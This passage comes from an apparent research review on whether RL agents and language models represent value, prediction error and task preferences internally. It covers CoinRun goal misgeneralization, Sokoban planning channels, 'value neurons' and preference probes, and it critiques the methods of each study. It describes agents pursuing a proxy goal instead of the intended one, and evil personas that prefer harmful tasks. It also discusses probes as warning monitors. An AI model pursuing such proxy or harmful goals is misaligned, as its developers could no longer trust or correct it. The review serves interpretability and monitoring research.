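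An observer who could read this critic perfectly would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, and would have been wrong every time about what it did next. The critic's estimates shape the actor only during training. On the training levels, "keep moving right" and "go to the wall" require nearly the same actions, so the critic's feedback did not favor one over the other. The actor learned to keep moving right while the critic valued reaching the wall, even though the two shared most of their layers.

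Langosco and colleagues describe the wall as the critic's proxy goal, but a critic forecasts reward and doesn't pursue anything. Its estimate was wrong, since a wall with no coin beside it is worth nothing. The actor's behavior also has a simpler explanation than a goal of moving right. Neither the actor nor the critic had encountered the space behind a wall, and the agent may just have continued with the action it used most. Under either explanation, the critic's estimate didn't predict the behavior. The case shows that an agent doesn't always go where its critic's estimate is highest, but it leaves open what can be inferred about goals from value estimates.

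Agents became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reproduced the failure and tried a different remedy. An agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. A person then chose between them by looking at example images. The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, an improvement of 16.2% over the study's baseline, compared with 3.6% for a standard agent.

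In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined the actor's internals. They let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever its choice of action was uncertain. The agent mostly did so at the end wall, long after it had passed the coin. They then trained a second network to decide when to call the expert. Given the screen image, this network called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. Given the agent's late activations instead, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it seemed to rely on ledges.

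Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all. That claim may be slightly too strong, because the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have. But if the activations carry almost no information about the coin, even an ideal probe could not show that the agent was passing up what its developers wanted it to collect.

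### Looking for value in the actor

An agent's choices can fit a set of value scores without showing that the agent computes them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and color in mazes. Some had one goal, and others had a second goal after the first. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new, and fitted a score for each object to the agent's choices. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Features of the first goal kept high scores even when the second goal didn't share them. But Brown and Young calculated these scores from behavior, and learned responses could produce the same pattern without the agent computing any score, as Hayden and Niv argue for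 animals.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little value information in a good actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent on an assembly line that must accept good parts and reject defective ones. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each correct decision and never makes a mistake. Ignoring discounting, the value is 5 when five parts remain and 1 when one remains, whatever the condition of the current part. The right action depends only on that condition, so an ideal actor could discard all information about value. An ideal critic could likewise discard the condition of the current part.

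Garcin and colleagues measured how much information about future reward agents' activations carried in Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared layers with agents that had a separate network for each. Using separate networks raised this information by 41% in the critic, as expected, but also by 37% in the actor, although the actor was not trained to predict value.

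The explanation seems to be that the agents saw different data. A critic influences which actions training reinforces, and so which situations the agent meets. The agents with separate networks met situations in which the screen revealed more about value, but the share of this information that the actor kept did not change significantly. A probe could therefore find more information about value in one actor than in another just because their screens differ. To guard against this, researchers need a probe trained on the screen alone, the equivalent of a text-only baseline.

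Value signals are also harder to interpret when the actor and critic share layers. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the critic needs features that predict future reward, while the actor needs features that help it choose actions. The critic may therefore be the only part that uses a value signal found in a shared layer.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, searched for value in agents that play the two-player game Pong, mainly in one whose actor and critic were separate networks. They wanted a probe that needed no labels, which would be useful wherever no critic is available to provide them. Their idea was that one player's gain is the other's loss. If s is a moment in the game as one player sees it and s′ is the same moment from the other side, a probe f that reads value should give f(s) = −f(s′). They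 trained the probe to minimise

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two readings are exact opposites. A probe that always output 0 would also make this loss zero, so the second part, weighted by α, pushes the readings towards 1 or −1.

In the late layers of the critic, this method had some success finding directions that behaved like value. In the actor, and in earlier layers, it found directions that tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Like value, these features reverse when the players swap places, and the formula gives them a lower loss than accurate value estimates. For example, if one player has a slight advantage early in a rally, the true values might be 0.1 and −0.1. A probe that reads them correctly has a consistency loss of zero, but the second part of its loss is α(0.9² + 0.9²),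 or 1.62α. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has a total loss of zero. This is true for any α, which may be why changing the weight helped little.

Dumas and colleagues also trained supervised probes to reproduce the critic's output from the activations, and these did find value in the actor. However, the critic's estimates were poor labels. They stayed roughly even until the ball had passed one of the players, so a probe could match them fairly well just by detecting that. The researchers call their work an initial exploration and did not quantify how well any of the probes performed. A commenter suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts and checking whether the probe's reading falls, and the researchers agreed that this would be a good addition. Like the edits in Crafter, it would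 change the player's prospects without moving the ball.

The Pong results therefore give little reason to think that actors in simple games compute value, but they don't rule it out. Language models may differ, since Choi and colleagues read expected reward from the actor's hidden states with a linear probe. They kept updating the probe as training changed the model.

### Plans and negative signals in a Sokoban network

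An actor without a value estimate may still represent where it is going. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that appear to track the cheese that serves as the goal in its mazes. A channel is a grid of activations with one entry for each location in the image. By editing these channels, the researchers could partly redirect the agent to a square of their choice. On one measure of how likely the agent was to follow the path to that square, editing a single channel scored 0.65 and editing all 11 scored 0.70. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also track it in other ways.

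A network that plays Sokoban has a much more complete representation of its plans. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning procedure, and found that 59 of the network's 96 main channels hold planned moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will go right. These channels resemble dedicated neurons more than a mixed population, and the researchers could read the plan from them without a probe.

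Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 planning channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they also erased random sets of 37 planning channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. When they rewrote the box channels to call for a different action, the agent took that action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on linear probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes put on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

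The network builds a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When the path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The connections that normally extend the path then carry the negative signal back along it, which weakens the failed section until an alternative can replace it. In one level, turning the negative activations at a wall positive made the network produce a plan that went through the wall. The same edit was tested in 512 levels, at places where a section of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative activation. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

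The signal resembles value in that it spreads from good and bad outcomes and determines which path the network takes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to Q, the value of taking a particular action in a given state, but it leaves out part of the reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, and the activations don't reflect this. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects to its target sooner. The researchers showed this by giving the network two half-built paths, of 13 and 7 steps, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer one, which reduced its reward by an extra 0.6. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

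Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. The evidence for planning is strong, but "value" seems too strong a word for these activations, because they rank candidate routes and their size does not correspond to an amount of expected reward. The researchers think the network's critic probably counts the active squares in the planning channels. If so, the critic accounts for path length but the signals that choose the path do not, so the two would disagree about the 13-step route.

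Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels, but they all had the same design and played the same game. The explanation is still incomplete even for the original network. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes makes the agent choose a different plan, and the researchers could not find out why.

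## Expected success and prediction error in language models

PPO uses its critic only during training, and GRPO has no critic, so any value estimate in a finished language model must be in the actor, the network that generates the text. Xu and colleagues looked for such an estimate in open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They report a small "reward subsystem" of value neurons and dopamine neurons, where a neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state.

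### A forecast before the first word

The search for value neurons starts with a probe that reads one layer's hidden state. The model works through a problem, a checker marks the answer 1 or 0, and the probe gives a reading V after every token. TD learning fits the probe so that each reading matches the next one and the last reading matches the mark. No reward arrives along the way, so the errors are

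δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) during the answer, and δ = r − V(s_T) at the end

with γ almost exactly 1. Xu and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared errors. They argue that a probe fitted directly to the final mark could rely on fixed features of the question, while TD learning makes it follow the reasoning.

Taken literally, Xu and colleagues' formula gives little protection against inaccurate probes. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and it becomes clear halfway through the answer whether it will succeed. A perfect probe jumps from 0.5 to 1 or 0, which gives a loss of 0.5², or 0.25. A probe that reads 0.5 throughout has the same loss, which comes at the end. A probe that moves only to 0.75 or 0.25 has a loss of 0.125, lower than both. Standard TD learning avoids this problem by treating the next reading as a fixed target, but the published formula doesn't show whether Xu and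 colleagues did so. However, all three probes start at the correct 0.5, and the main tests use the starting reading.

That reading comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Xu and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well it predicts whether the model goes on to solve the problem. To prune the probe, they rank the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's first layer, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and measure the AUROC again. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC barely changed when they removed 99% of the coordinates. The same happened in Llama and Phi models, and on science questions, programming tasks and general instructions. The remaining coordinates are the value neurons. The hidden state of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 3,584 coordinates, so 1% is about 36.

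The forecast is only moderately good. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole hidden state and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone scored 0.62. The value neurons scored higher than question length in six of the eight comparisons, but lower in both on the smallest model. The reported scores also use the best pruning ratio, which inflates them if the same problems were used to choose it. MATH500, the main benchmark, has only 500 competition problems, so holding out a fifth leaves 100, and the typical chance error in an AUROC is then about 0.05.

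A probe fitted to MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length. The activations therefore probably carry some information about success beyond length. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe can pick up signs of a failed solution in the model's text.

### What 36 coordinates can show

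Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a small set of coordinates. The best forecast of a yes-or-no outcome is a single number, so a few coordinates could in principle hold all the relevant information. But a network could also encode that number along a direction that uses all 3,584 coordinates equally. Xu and colleagues also suggest that, under the superposition hypothesis, a network should give its most frequent and important concepts dedicated space.

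The pruning result is weaker evidence for dedicated neurons than it looks. Suppose each of 36 coordinates has a correlation of only 0.2 with success, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. Success then accounts for 4% of the variation in each coordinate, yet the best weighted sum of all 36 has a correlation of 0.77 with success. These coordinates would be as mixed as most amygdala cells, but they would still pass the pruning test. If information about success were spread widely enough, a new probe fitted to a random 1% of the coordinates might do almost as well. To call a coordinate dedicated, researchers would also have to vary topic, wording and length separately from success and show that the coordinate does not change with them.

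The positions of these coordinates are fairly stable. Xu and colleagues compared the Qwen base model with two versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Each version shared about 16 of its top 36 coordinates with the base model, while fewer than one would be expected by chance. Much of what the probe reads was therefore present before the reinforcement learning.

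### Removing one coordinate in a hundred

To test whether the model uses these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, which normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. They compared this with zeroing random coordinates, coordinates chosen by an identical probe for predicting the next token, and coordinates chosen by Wanda, which ranks parts of a network by the size of both weights and activations.

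| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The effect is very large, so the model clearly depends on these coordinates for something. But a model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to solve the easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests instead that the model can no longer do mathematics, or perhaps write coherently. Examples of the failed answers would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues report only the accuracy.

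One explanation, also given in the paper, is that the value neurons overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. The value probe takes the hidden state without rescaling it, so a coordinate's size can affect how much weight it gets. Zeroing a large coordinate also changes the hidden state much more than zeroing a small one. Suppose a coordinate normally stays between 49 and 51, and its small variation around 50 carries the forecast. Setting it to zero erases the forecast, but also shifts the coordinate by about 50 units, when the forecast never shifted it by more than one. Later layers would then receive an input unlike any in training. Replacing the coordinate with its average would remove the forecast without this large shift.

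Xu and colleagues tested some versions of this explanation in layer 2. Removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 38.2 points. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", the few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, lowered it by 9.4 points. Three other controls, based on extreme activations, unusually influential weights and tokens that attract most of the model's attention, lowered it by at most 2 points each. A selection method that always favored large coordinates should also have picked many of the same ones for the value probe and the next-token probe, but the overlap was barely above chance. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result. A closer control would match each value neuron with another coordinate of the same average size and variation.

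Removing the coordinates to which a probe gave the largest weights for next-token prediction had no effect, even though predicting the next token is what the model does. The size of a probe's weights therefore seems to be a poor guide to what the network relies on.

The main evidence that the value neurons are specific to reward comes from comparing reasoning with factual recall, again in layer 2.

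| Benchmark | Task | Before | After | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% | 49% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 93.0% | 52.8% | 57% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% | 81% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% | 89% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% | 108% |

General damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a recall answer is only a few words long. Suppose removing the coordinates has nothing to do with value but causes the model to make an error that ruins its answer about once every 420 tokens. That would cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0% on 300-token solutions, but would lower PopQA accuracy only from 42.6% to 42.1% on five-token answers. A fairer comparison would include a long task that needs little judgement, such as copying a page of text. Accuracy on that task should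 fall if the damage is general, but not if the model has only lost an estimate of success.

The comparison also doesn't establish that the coordinates are specific to reward. Recall answers can be right or wrong too, so a general estimate of expected success should cover them. Recall was spared, which suggests that the coordinates matter for multi-step reasoning.

Xu and colleagues are mostly careful in their claims. They describe the interventions as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence" and credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. But they go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that the experiments "confirm that value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals".

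### Labels for a prediction error

The model's dopamine neurons are named after the brain cells that signal reward prediction error, and they require a label that measures changes in expected success. Xu and colleagues divide each answer into paragraphs. At every paragraph break, they have the model finish the problem several times from that point and use the share of correct completions as the estimated value. If two of eight completions succeed before a paragraph and seven of eight succeed after it, the paragraph's prediction error is 0.875 − 0.25, or about +0.63. This label is more informative than a single mark for the whole answer because it shows where the model's estimated chance of success changed.

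The researchers train a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden state. They first rescale each coordinate using its mean and spread over the whole answer, then average over each paragraph. They train and test the probe only on paragraphs whose error is larger than 0.3 in either direction. When they prune this probe by weight size, its rank correlation with the errors again stays nearly constant.

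However, the correlation is low. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.28 with the threshold at 0.3 and 0.15 with the threshold at 0.1. Noisy labels may partly explain this. With eight completions at each break and a true value of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of 0.25, so some of the large "surprises" would be due to chance. Chance should matter less for larger surprises, yet raising the threshold to 0.4 lowered the correlation to 0.19, possibly because there were fewer paragraphs to learn from.

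The most striking evidence comes from a single coordinate, number 1,517 in layer 5. It peaks in one answer when the model finds a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dips in another when the model makes a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on a second mathematics benchmark, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, the plotted answers are chosen examples, and a coordinate that responded to the wording of breakthroughs and mistakes would look the same. Researchers could test for this by comparing similarly worded steps that do and don't change the chance of success. Prediction error should be near zero when a step succeeds as expected, even if its wording is triumphant.

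Xu and colleagues also report that removing value neurons from earlier layers disrupts this coordinate, which they take as a sign that the two groups work together. But they removed 20% of the coordinates from the 14-billion-parameter model. Removing 1% had already severely impaired the 7-billion-parameter model, so the disruption of later signals is unsurprising. Removing a random 20% did much less damage, but this again shows only that the chosen coordinates are important.

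### Sparse autoencoders and games in a prompt

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided picking out single coordinates. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and each a is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty on the size of the a's, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each direction, usually called a feature, will then represent one concept. Training needs no labels, so the method can find signals that no one thought to look for, but researchers must then work out what each feature means.

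Llama 3 70B played a small game described in the prompt. In each round, it chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange depending on its choice, chose left or right again, and received points. Each of 100 runs lasted 30 rounds, and the moves in the first seven were random. The model often found the best sequence, so it was learning from reward without any change to its weights. A Q-learning agent, which updates its estimate of each action's value by TD errors, predicted the model's choices better than an agent that uses only the immediate reward.

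Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers, then compared every active feature with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning agent. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Picking the best of so many candidates inflates the correlation, and TD errors tend to shrink as an agent learns, so any feature that fades over a run would match them to some extent. The researchers also averaged the errors over the last four moves, partly because this fitted the activations well. When they changed the rewards or the effects of the first choice partway through a run, the feature jumped when the TD error did, which is better evidence because a signal that merely faded would not jump.

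They tested whether the model uses the feature by replacing the hidden state in layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving that one feature out. The model then earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learning agent. When they instead multiplied the feature by −10, features in later layers matched the agent's values and TD errors less closely. As a control, they removed the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation with TD error, and this did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning. It helps that the control shares the reconstruction step, but a feature chosen for its low correlation may also have little effect on the model. An equally active feature would have been a stronger comparison.

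In another task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted them better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was not only memorising the moves. It might still have been copying moves from the best previous episode, so Demircan and colleagues also tested it on a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points, where such copying performs at about chance. The model still predicted well, which is convincing evidence that it was doing more than copying.

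Their last task contained no rewards. The prompt listed words in an order produced by a random walk on a hidden network of 15 connected points, and the model had to predict the next word. TD learning can also predict which points a walk will visit later, and features in the model matched the errors from this kind of TD learning with a correlation of 0.60. Their correlation with a simpler measure of surprise at the next word was only 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible score was 25%. A TD-like feature in a language model can therefore represent an error in predicting what comes next without representing whether it is good or bad.

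The researchers repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar correlations. Both models were worse than Llama at the apple-and-orange game, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well. If a model can contain TD-like features without acting on them very effectively, finding them is weak evidence of what drives its behavior.

Even an apparently successful intervention needs a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An easy check would be to rerun the same search on an untrained copy of Llama. An untrained network cannot have learned to do TD learning,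 but some of its features may still correlate with TD error because its activations depend on the points and words in the prompt.

### Which neurons are clean?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several researchers disputed this view in 2026. If they are right, looking for neurons dedicated to value is more reasonable.

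*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, makes the boldest claim. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that about another 7% have two related functions. He argues that many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one concept. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single function.

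Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still activate in unrelated settings at different times, which matters for anyone hoping to read a single neuron. One of their examples adds the name John both in prompts about who wrote a certain Gospel and in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Its contribution is clear, but its activation alone doesn't show which subject the model is dealing with.

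Cammarata's estimate and Shone and Dunlap's 1% both refer to units in the feed-forward blocks, while Xu and colleagues refer to coordinates of the hidden state. An active feed-forward unit adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state, and that vector usually changes many coordinates. Suppose one unit writes (0.6, 0.8) and another writes (0.8, −0.6). If their activations are p and q, the first coordinate receives 0.6p + 0.8q, which is a mixture even if each unit has one clear job. Evidence that feed-forward units have one main job is therefore not evidence that hidden-state coordinates do. Neither figure is a test of value, because a unit with one main job may have nothing to do with expected success.

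Other evidence on feed-forward neurons is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from one model's expert blocks and raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, which is a lot to read even if each neuron is easy to describe.

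Single neurons have less of an advantage for monitoring, where the performance of a readout matters most. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked without any training detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If the same holds for value, single neurons would be most useful where labels are missing, since a probe trained on good labels would do better.

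### A forecast without a wish

The labels used to identify value neurons record whether a checker marked the final answer correct. The probe can therefore show at most that the activations contain a prediction of that mark. A language model could predict whether a solution will be correct without being disposed to make it correct.

Forecasting success can help a model predict text, even when no reward is involved. Training text includes worked solutions, failed attempts and corrections, so a model that can detect when an argument is going wrong will be better at predicting the next sentence. This fits the finding that many of the value neurons in Qwen were already present in the base model. It also fits the finding of TD-like features in Llama, a model that Demircan and colleagues describe as trained only to predict the next token.

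A forecast of success is evidence about a model's aims only if the model's choices follow it. An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that they do so only partly. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the researchers kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% when they kept a random continuation and 67.3% when they asked the model which was best. Selecting by the probe's forecast should have added little if the models were already using that forecast to choose their steps.

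A direct test would be to offer a model two ways to solve a problem, change its internal forecast of success for one of them, and see whether it switches. Even if it did, the model might be selecting for either a correct answer or a high score. Labels from an accurate checker can't distinguish these, because the checker gives high scores to correct answers.

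## Preferences and emotional valence in language models

A model can predict that an answer will succeed without preferring that outcome. To identify a model's preferences, researchers have it choose between options, then search its activations for patterns that predict its choices. Other researchers use text about joy, fear or despair to look for emotional valence in the activations. Either signal could in principle serve as a warning, for example if a model came to prefer harmful tasks or if its activations just before cheating resembled those associated with desperation.

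### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The order of the options can affect the answer, so they asked each question in both orders and pooled the results.

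They then gave each event a utility, a number that is higher the more the model favors the event. In their version, each utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so Φ(0) is 0.5. Later work on tasks uses a simpler form:

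P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

Suppose writing a proof has a utility of 1.1 and formatting a spreadsheet has 0.3. The difference is 0.8, and Φ(0.8) is 0.79, so the model should choose the proof about 79 times in 100. Fitting adjusts all the utilities until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between utilities, as in the choice formula that Xu and colleagues cite, so the scale can rank tasks but can't show whether any of them has positive value for the model.

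A scale like this only works if the model's choices are consistent. No set of utilities can fit a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer in larger models, falling below 1% in the largest. They also trained linear probes to predict an event's utility from the hidden state. In larger models, the probes came closer to matching the fitted utilities at predicting choices. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a later study in which Ren and colleagues asked models which of two conversations had made them happier. In 12 open models, probes predicted 82.9% of the answers, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers.

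These results show that activations contain information about choices. This is a modest finding, because something in the activations has to produce the choice, and a description of the event may be enough to predict it.

### A preference probe in Gemma

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 research report, tried to separate preference from description. It used tasks instead of imagined events, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to choose one of two tasks and then start doing it. The 10,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and each appeared in about 15 comparisons. Gemma favored mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. When the researcher repeated the measurement, the utilities estimated from Gemma's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

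The probe read Gemma's hidden state halfway through the network, at the token that opens the model's turn. The prompt contained a single task and didn't mention a choice, so the probe couldn't pick up a comparison between two options. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.86. It also identified the task Gemma would choose in 77% of pairs, compared with about 87% for the utilities themselves.

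A probe that only detected mathematics would do quite well here, because Gemma favors mathematics. The researcher therefore trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. A baseline that used only the text, converted to lists of numbers by a small model, reached 0.35. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounts for 67% of the variation in utility and the baseline for 12%.

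That comparison overstates the probe's advantage. A reader pointed out that the baseline model had only 22 million parameters, while Gemma has 27 billion. When the researcher switched to a text model with 8 billion parameters, the baseline rose to almost 0.63. A follow-up paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), used the stronger baseline. The probe still beat it, with correlations on held-out topics of 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The activations contain some information about preference that a good summary of the text lacks, but much less than the gap between 0.82 and 0.35 suggests.

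The probe also scored 0.63 on Gemma's base model, the version before developers train it to act as an assistant. A base model has no settled preferences between tasks, yet its activations predicted the finished model's choices fairly well. The report discusses two possible explanations. The base model may already represent what a character in a text would value, because this helps it predict what the character does next, and the assistant may inherit this ability. Or the base model may represent only descriptive features that correlate with preference, such as how complex or harmful a task is.

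The stronger text baseline favors the second explanation, because a model built to summarise text doesn't play a character, yet it scored nearly as well. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.82 is therefore more interesting than the 0.63. It was largest for harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding, where developers concentrate their training. However, some of the improvement may come from a difference in which token each probe read. The finished model may have learned to gather information at the token that opens its turn, whereas the base model's probe had to use the last token of the prompt.

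A commenter proposed a better test, predicting each model's preferences both from its own activations and from another model's. If the probes detect preferences and not just descriptions, each model's own activations should predict its preferences best.

### Telling the model what to like

After Biane and colleagues made mice dislike vanilla milk, the decoder still identified the milk, which showed that it was reading the milk's identity rather than its value. In a similar test in the Gemma report, instructions such as "You hate cheese" changed which tasks the model chose, and the researcher checked whether the probe's readings changed too.

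Across eight topics that the probe had not been trained on, including cheese, cats and gardening, changes in the probe's reading correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often Gemma chose tasks on the topic. In a harder version, the instruction concerned cheese but the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, and the correlation was still 0.86. The researcher also wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, identical except for one sentence expressing an interest or a dislike. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases and second in the other four.

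This is good evidence that the probe reads more than the task's identity. However, the instructions state the preference, so a direction meaning "the prompt describes this as something liked" would also pass. Gilg and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. By default, the probe scored the harmless request higher by 4.52 on average. When a prompt told Gemma to be evil, the probe scored the harmful one higher by 1.15. A probe on the text model's output scored the harmless request higher in both cases, by 3.23 by default and by 1.01 with the evil prompt.

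Gilg and colleagues stress that only Gemma's probe changed sign. But the text model's preference for harmless requests also shrank by about two thirds, so the two results differ only in degree.

Their probe also responds to things that are not tasks. In Gemma, it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed. The probe's direction may therefore represent something broader than a preference between tasks, such as whether the assistant would endorse a piece of text.

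### Preferences that depend on the persona

Language models can play many characters, or personas, whose preferences can differ sharply from those of the default assistant. In the first Gemma report, the probe trained on the default assistant worked well for a practical Midwesterner (correlation 0.74) and a lover of beauty who despises mathematics (0.73), but much less well for a villain (0.38). A developer would most want to know the preferences of the sadist persona, whose favorite tasks were harmful requests. For that persona the correlation was −0.16, which means the probe's predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction.

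A probe trained on the villain did far better on the sadist, with a correlation of 0.68. According to the report, this suggests that the personas share some way of representing what they value. But the villain and the sadist could also just like similar tasks, and a probe that detected those tasks would transfer even if it didn't measure how either persona evaluates them.

Gilg and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing how well a probe transfers between two personas with how similar the personas' preferences are. In all 42 pairings of seven personas, the probe did better than the similarity would predict. For example, the evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but at +0.24 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. The personas therefore share something beyond similar preferences, although a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of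 the variation.

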